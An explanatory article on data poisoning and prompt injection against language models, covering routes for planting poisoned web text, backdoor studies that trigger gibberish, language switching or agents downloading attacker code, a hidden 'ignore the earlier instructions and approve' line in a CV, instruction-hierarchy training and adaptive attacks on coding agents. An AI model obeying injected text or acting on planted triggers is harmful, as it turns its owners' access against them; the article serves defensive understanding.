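# Data poisoning and prompt injection: why security monitoring may miss them and what behavioural detection can catch

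## What are the two attacks, and what does conventional monitoring look for?

Data poisoning and prompt injection attack an artificial intelligence system through the text it learns from or reads. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds to a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a trained model's input, and the model follows that text as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. Neither attack needs malicious software, a stolen password or a programming flaw, which are what most security monitoring is designed to find.

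Poisoning can begin with a planted web page. Publishers of very large training datasets may release only a list of web addresses, and each developer then downloads the pages. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards trains on the attacker's text. The attacker does this without touching the developer's computers, possibly before the model exists.

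Prompt injection can begin with an email. In *Prompt injection explained* (2023), Simon Willison imagined an assistant that reads, summarises and answers its owner's mail. A stranger sends the owner an email that tells the assistant to find messages about password resets, forward them to an outside address and delete the traces. If the assistant follows these instructions as if they came from its owner, the stranger receives the messages. An assistant that could also open documents could forward files in the same way.

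The two attacks require different kinds of access. In data poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker controls part of the training data. Poisoning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model is affected. Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, and some changes its answers to a few chosen queries. It can also create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger, such as a phrase or a date, is present. Vassilev and colleagues list several outcomes, including a coding model that suggests insecure code and a trigger word that makes a model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

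Prompt injection does not change the model's weights. The attacker only needs to get text into the model's input while it is running. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. In Willison's example, a user tells a translation app to produce pirate talk instead of French, and it complies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something the model will retrieve, such as a web page, a shared document or the email to Willison's imaginary assistant.

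People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get past the model's rules, for example to obtain instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, distinguishes the two in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from someone else. The difference matters for monitoring because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case. Other writers distinguish the two less sharply. The 2025 list of risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, puts jailbreaking under prompt injection, a grouping that Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* discusses. Vassilev and colleagues treat a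 jailbreak as one kind of attack by a system's primary user, but they allow that an attacker might inject one.

The collective term "AI-native attack" is even looser. It comes mainly from companies that sell or write about security products, and they disagree on its scope. NHIMG's *AI-Native Attack*, a glossary entry for specialists in the accounts and keys that software uses, gives prompt injection, jailbreaks and manipulating guardrails as examples but does not list training data poisoning. IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* uses the term in a discussion that includes poisoning, copying a model through repeated queries, and inputs designed to make a model misclassify. Researchers more often use the term "adversarial machine learning", which appears in NIST's title. "AI-native attack" is most useful when it means an attack that works through what a model learns or reads rather than through a flaw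 in the software around it. This definition covers both poisoning and injection and distinguishes them from conventional intrusion, which is unauthorised access to a computer system by means such as malware, stolen credentials or a software flaw.

### How a model learns, reads and acts

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training usually starts with pre-training on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. For each passage, the training software compares the model's predictions with the token that comes next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token a little more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good answers. In Vassilev and colleagues' example pipeline, people also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement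 learning adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

An attacker can target any of these stages. The first is vulnerable because it uses more text than any staff of reviewers could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens of training text. The later stages use far less data, but developers may gather it from many contributors. Different organisations also do different parts of the work, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model inherits whatever that model learned before, including any backdoor that survives the fine-tuning.

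After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and its behaviour depends on its prompt, the text it receives. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes a model as a function *f* that takes a prompt *p* and returns a response *f*(*p*). In an application, *p* is an instruction joined to some data. For example, a social media company that filters spam might join the instruction "decide whether this post is spam" to a post. The model receives both as one sequence, even though the company wrote the instruction and a stranger wrote the post.

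A real prompt usually has more parts than that. It may start with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the model's job and its limits, followed by the conversation so far and any documents the application has fetched. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Any text within it can influence the next response, regardless of who wrote it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. The model only writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details. Software outside the model then carries out the request. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge in attacking an email assistant, the model had one tool, which sent email. Each call contained the tool's name, the recipient's address and the body of the message. The system prompt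 stated that all emails came from outside parties and that the model should send mail only when the user clearly asked.

An agent works in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads that result before choosing its next step. An agent asked to summarise the morning's mail might call a search tool, read the results and write the summary. If one of the messages contains an injected instruction, the agent may instead call the tool that sends email, with whatever access its owner has given it.

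### How security monitoring decides that something is an attack

The oldest of the common methods is to search for the signatures of known threats. The network-security company Corelight defines a signature as a unique pattern, such as a sequence of bytes in a file or in network traffic. Researchers extract signatures from malware specimens, and monitoring software compares new files and traffic against the collection. A match is strong evidence, but the method cannot detect a threat until someone has written a signature for it.

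Rules over log events look for patterns of behaviour instead of known samples. Computers record logins, file accesses, permission changes and much else, and an analyst can write a rule that combines these records. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an account fails to log in twenty times, then succeeds from an unfamiliar country and creates a new administrator. Each event alone might be innocent. The analyst bases the rule on how intrusions usually proceed, so it too depends on a previous attack or a good guess about a future one.

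Anomaly detection instead starts with a picture of normal activity and flags departures from it. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the field, traces the idea of finding misuse in audit records to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, and names Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987) as the field's seminal work. Denning's premise is that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so a monitor can find security violations by looking for abnormal patterns of use. For example, someone who guesses passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins, and someone who has taken over another person's account will probably work at different hours and open different files.

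In Denning's model, the monitor keeps a statistical profile of each user, program or machine. One of the simplest profiles records the mean and standard deviation of some count, and the monitor raises an alert when a new value lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15, then setting *d* = 4 triggers an alert above 100 files. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of values, here one in sixteen, fall that far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the employee's habits do not change. The method therefore works only if normal behaviour is fairly stable and the attack changes something the monitor counts by enough to cross the threshold. An intruder who opens 90 files would not trigger an alert.

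Organisations apply these methods through several products that monitor different activity. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on individual laptops and servers and monitors which processes start, which files they change and which connections they open. It can stop a process as well as report it. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website, checking for input that exploits known kinds of flaw, such as database commands in a field meant for a name. Data-loss prevention searches outgoing information for protected material, such as card numbers or documents with a confidential label. An opinion article in Techzine describes older versions as built for structured flows: email attachments, file transfers and database exports.

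According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and its partners, a security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from firewalls, endpoints and applications in one place. It converts them to a common format, since one product may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", then applies rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity to the combined record. A SIEM misses anything recorded only in logs it doesn't receive. In the agencies' example, an organisation that connects ten of its twelve directory servers gets no information from the other two. The guidance's companion, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, ranks the sources to connect, beginning with EDR, network devices and the servers that manage user accounts.

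Conventional monitoring also looks for attacks that use no malware. The same agencies give particular attention to "living off the land", in which an intruder uses only the legitimate tools already on a computer. Because this leaves no malicious file to match, they recommend learning how users and applications normally behave and examining deviations. This approach applies Denning's premise, and it is the existing method that comes closest to addressing an attack made of ordinary text. However, its baseline still describes the behaviour of accounts, programs and machines.

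### Measuring a detector

Four measures recur in the research on both attacks. Imagine a detector that examines 10,000 emails, of which 100 contain an injected instruction.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks (90 of 189, or about 48%). So although a 1% false-positive rate looks excellent, slightly more than half of the detector's alerts are false.

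Precision falls further as attacks become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 emails were attacks, the same detector would catch 9 of them and flag about 100 harmless messages, for a precision of about 8%. With a detection rate *r*, a false-positive rate *f* and a share *a* of attacks among all items, precision equals *ra* / (*ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)). Researchers often test detectors on collections in which half the items are attacks, so high precision there may be a poor guide to precision on an organisation's own mail. A NIST (2003) bulletin on testing intrusion detectors ties the measurement of false alarms to a given environment and period. The SIEM guidance describes the practical result of low precision as alert fatigue, in which staff who face a stream of false alarms miss the real ones or respond late.

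The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, so it measures the attack's effect rather than the detector's verdict. If the model would obey 20 of the 100 injected emails, the rate without a detector is 20%. A detector that blocks 90 of the 100 may not cut the rate to 2%, because the 10 it misses may be the most skilfully written. If the model obeys 8 of those, the rate is 8%. An attacker with a 2% chance at each independent attempt has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50, and Willison argues for this kind of reason that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security. An adaptive attacker, who sees how a defence responds and revises the attack, can succeed more often than one who only repeats it.

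## How does poisoned training data change a model?

Anyone can publish on the public web, but poisoned text affects a model only if the developer collects it and doesn't filter it out.

### Routes into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, priced the expired domains that published datasets still link to. For $60 they could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million captioned images. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulated attack on their own copy of the data, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the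 time.

Wikipedia gives attackers another way to poison training data. Its volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be included before volunteers removed them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of the English articles if nothing else stopped the attacker, though they expected editing limits and address bans to keep the real figure lower.

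The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Anyone downloading the images can use the hashes to discard altered files, but this also discards images that were changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

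An attacker can also post comments on other people's web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such comments end up in training data. The researchers simulated adding comments to pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 0.13% of pages could carry an inserted comment into training data.

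At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated software. However, their estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number. They also ruled out advertisements as a route, because the text that crawlers extract does not include an advertisement's main content.

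Developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the practicality of such infiltration less well.

An attacker can also publish a finished model and wait for others to download its weights. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning and separates it from data poisoning, because the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the examples. Some published models contain backdoors that emerge only after the victim fine-tunes the model, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

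### How training links a trigger to a behaviour

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. With *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones, the loss is an average over all of them:

*L* = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ + *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₘ) / (*n* + *m*)

Each *C* is the loss on one clean example, and each *P* is the loss on one poisoned example. The training software handles both the same way.

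Suppose every poisoned example contains an unusual phrase followed by random text. At first the model gives ordinary text a high probability after the phrase, so every *P* is high. Making random text more probable everywhere would lower the *P* terms but raise all the *C* terms. Making it more probable only after the phrase lowers the *P* terms and barely changes the *C* terms, because the phrase does not occur in the clean examples. Many small adjustments of this kind produce a backdoor.

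This also suggests why extra clean data may give little protection. Clean examples without the phrase train the model against producing random text in general, but they don't show it normal text following the phrase. Training also proceeds in small batches, so each poisoned example changes the weights when its batch comes up, however many clean batches surround it. The clean batches may gradually weaken the link between the phrase and random text.

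Clean examples can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request carried the trigger, the user name Michael, and each answer was an outdated bird name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such answers could give some models a general 19th-century manner, but only 8.1% of this model's replies to Michael on other subjects showed it. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James and Alice to the training data, answered with current bird names. The share rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other names.

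Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the added examples make the name Michael a better predictor of the old-fashioned answers than the question about birds. The name and the question always occur together in the original 600 examples, but the added examples contain the question without the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones for this to work, and mixing in unrelated instructions weakened the effect. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore underestimate its effect in the full mixture.

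### Why behaviour without the trigger stays the same

Training brings the weights close to a minimum of the clean loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the combined loss as (1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. They prove that if both losses are smooth, a small ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε but generally raises the clean loss by an amount proportional to ε². Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would then cut the rise in clean loss by a factor of 10,000.

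*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reports a similar result for a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. Its accuracy on clean inputs also changes only with the square of the poisoned share. The paper then examines how strong, and so how conspicuous, a trigger must be. If the neuron's internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 10,000 needs a trigger 100 times as strong. If the neuron learns its features from the data, as modern networks do, a trigger 10 times as strong is enough. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor with few poisoned examples, but the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share falls, so the theory does not fully explain attacks that keep working with the same trigger at smaller shares.

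In experiments on language models, poisoning has consistently had little effect on ordinary performance. When Souly and colleagues put a backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, its scores on seven standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. A developer who checks a model only on ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

### General damage, false beliefs and backdoors

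A trigger doesn't help an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, and the clean training examples counteract the poisoned ones. Halder and colleagues measured this damage by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about a text. At a perplexity of 20, a model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. Their proof gives a power of 2 for smooth losses, but the measured power was different and changed with model size and training time, so the squared rule is only a rough guide to real models. To produce measurable damage, they used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do.

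Other attackers may want a model to favour false or slanted claims about one subject. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included invented questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poisoned text made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. It led the models to assign higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company, including statements that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on clean instructions then removed much of the bias, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in a model with 709 million weights. This kind of slant has no secret trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may encounter it, and the poisoned text has to compete with all the other training text about the two companies.

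A backdoor avoids that competition because its trigger is rare. The trigger can be a phrase, but it can also be a particular sentence structure, as in attacks that Fendley and colleagues describe, or the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). The input-length attack succeeded about 91% of the time with 90 poisoned examples. Someone who tests a model without triggering the backdoor sees normal behaviour, however many questions they ask.

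### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, and an influential set of experiments used 0.1%. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, a model with 13 billion weights needs about 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would have to control about 260 million of them. That number would increase with the size of the model.

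Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times, for a total of 72 models.

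The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly degraded by then.

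The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In the curves Anthropic published for 250 documents, the 600-million-weight model changed last and finished with an increase of about 240, while the larger models reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. Models given half or double the usual amount of data also acquired the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

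The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and about 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-weight model. The attack worked on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on a partly trained copy of Pythia. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, which requires coherent output rather than gibberish. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned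 data, and putting several examples in one batch uses them all in a single update.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, which implies that 80% success would need about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger, although they warn that other formulas would fit too. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for more than 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tried.

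The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, reducing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in agents' tool calls and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but none of its attacks worked with fewer than 750.

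### How much does later training remove?

Developers usually keep training a model after it has seen the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia models they had poisoned to switch to German for at least 1,700 further steps on clean data. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Some models had at first switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but they soon stopped doing this, while the real trigger still worked fairly well. This would make a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

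Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked better. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 such examples, and almost to zero for Pythia after the full 2,000. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose examples so well.

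*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a backdoor can survive realistic later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

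In the most successful version of the attack, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the harmful command. By this generous measure, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests with the largest model. On similar tasks without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs.

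The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 3.2% for the imitation conversations and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a learned pattern of conversation but not a learned fact.

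They also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training. But in Souly and colleagues' own experiments, simulated safety training removed most of the effect. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in the planted behaviour, the amount of poison and the later training. However, the gibberish result alone does not show whether backdoors survive later training.

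### How far does the constant number extend?

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured before any fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, their data contained about half a million poisoned documents. When they cut this to 2,500 for the largest model, with the rare string as trigger, the agent produced the harmful command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. The effect was far weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor, despite using ten times as many documents as that backdoor needed, though this result comes from a single training run. All three model sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the study does not test whether the required number stays constant as datasets grow.

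It is also uncertain whether these results hold for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. If a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of its data, roughly one-fortieth of the smallest share that worked for Souly and colleagues. The trend across the four model sizes they tested gives some reason to expect that the attack would still work, and Hu and colleagues found larger models easier to poison, but neither study tested models close to that scale.

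The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. An attacker who posts comments in bulk, for example, cannot control which ones a developer keeps. The attacker also has to choose the text before training begins, and the developer can then examine the dataset and the finished model.

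## How does text that a model reads become an instruction?

Unlike poisoning, prompt injection works through the prompt, which an application assembles afresh each time it calls the model.

### One sequence of tokens

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a system that screens CVs for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the application adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore the earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview.

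The hidden text might be white letters on a white page. A recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the software extracts the letters without their colour. The application combines the developer's instruction and the extracted text into one sequence of tokens, and the hidden sentence influences the model's output in the same way as the instruction. If the hidden sentence makes a favourable verdict probable enough, the model writes one, and the candidate gets an interview.

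*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that role tags divide the input to modern models. These tags mark text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. The application's software inserts the tags, so an outsider normally cannot add them. A tool tag is supposed to mean that the model may use the text as information but must not obey it.

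However, the tags are also part of the model's input. Training makes a model likely to respond differently to text with different tags, but no separate program stops tool output from influencing the model's actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

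### What a parameterised query guarantees

Databases once had a similar-looking problem. Suppose a recruiter's website uses the database language SQL to look up applicants by surname. A careless programmer builds each query by putting whatever the visitor typed in quotation marks and adding it to a fixed command. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, uses the quotation marks to tell where the surname begins and ends. If an attacker types a quotation mark, the surname ends early and the parser reads the rest of the attacker's text as part of the command. That text could make the database return every applicant's record.

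A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the surname apart. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command, which fixes the table to search and the column to compare with a value. It then fills in the surname and uses it only as that value. Because parsing is over, the database treats a quotation mark in the surname as an ordinary character and cannot interpret anything the visitor types there as a command. The programmer therefore doesn't need to anticipate or recognise attacks.

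A language model processes the developer's instruction and the CV with the same weights, and it can only assess the CV by letting the CV's words influence its output. It has no earlier parsing stage that turns the instruction into a fixed procedure to run on the CV. David C writes that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can send the CV in a separate field of the request, but it still enters the same context window as the instruction.

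It may be unclear which text should count as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be information in one context and an instruction in another. If an employee asks an assistant to do the tasks listed in a manager's email, the assistant has to treat the email as a source of instructions. By contrast, a database can strictly separate data from commands without losing anything useful, because a surname never has to work as a command.

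According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and warns that engineers who treat it like SQL injection may rely on defences that cannot be as effective against it.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to another old problem, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. In the classic example, a compiler, a program that translates code, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the company's records. Similarly, the CV screener has the authority to approve interviews, and a candidate without that authority uses hidden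 text to trick the screener into approving one.

Programmers can repair the compiler by making it use the user's own permissions for any file the user names. This works because the compiler can track who supplied each file name. A language model's output depends on its whole prompt at once, so there is no comparable way to tell on whose behalf it made a particular tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can make an attack less likely and limit its effects, but they should plan as though an attacker might gain direct use of any tool the model can call. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model. This argument is about how current models work and does not prove that nobody could build a model with a real boundary.

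### Training models to rank instructions

Other researchers try to teach models whose instructions take priority. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally anything a tool returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the source ranked *i*. Working down the ranking:

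*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If a candidate does not meet the job's requirements, no response can both score the CV correctly and approve it, so the model should ignore the hidden text. But taken literally, the formula allows the model to follow an injected instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one, such as a request to mention a certain product in a summary. The developer would have to rule out such instructions in advance.

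Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind. In one, a high-ranking message contained an instruction to keep a PIN secret, and a lower-ranking message was designed to extract it. A second model wrote the attacks, tested them on the model being trained and revised them, while a short program checked whether each response followed the higher-ranking message. Training raised the model's resistance score from 44% to 100% on a fixed set of injection attacks against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

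The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attacks as they went. These attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model. Against the trained model, they succeeded in 11.7% and made an average of 52 attempts per assignment. Having the model check its own responses for violations reduced the success rate to 7.1%. Training therefore made adaptive attacks harder but did not stop them. The assignments were more like the training tasks than like an agent reading email, so 11.7% is not an estimate of the risk in any product.

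Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures that remain. They put the same passages of web text inside different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the tag. They then put user messages from real conversations inside tags that mark tool output. Across four open models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text. The models apparently represented text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text tagged as a user's.

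This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the researchers kept the injected command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% when it rated it most like user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, rather than by tracking where text came from. That would explain why a model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and then fail against a new attack. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

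Some researchers are trying to make it harder for a model to mistake where text came from. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. It rotates the embedding of every data token, so the same word enters as different numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. An attacker cannot undo this by choosing different words. The rotation made several models more robust on injection benchmarks, even without special safety training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a model's intermediate calculations as it runs, to strengthen the influence of higher-ranking text. On tests with conflicting instructions, this raised the share of responses that obeyed the higher-ranking instruction from under 18% to as much as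 92%. Both methods give the model a clearer signal, but how it responds still depends on what it learned in training.

A short ranking also leaves out distinctions that an agent may need. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn a fixed set of fewer than five levels. For example, an assistant that reads a mailbox receives emails from a manager and a stranger as the same kind of tool output, although its owner would trust them very differently.

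Recent models resist injection better than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to one the testers did not try. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an automatic safety check switched on, and none succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that set-up, which worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Rehberger's website responded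 to an ordinary request in a way that led the agent, through its own sensible-looking steps, to run the attacker's code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. Ranking instructions by source offers little protection against an attack that contains no harmful instruction.

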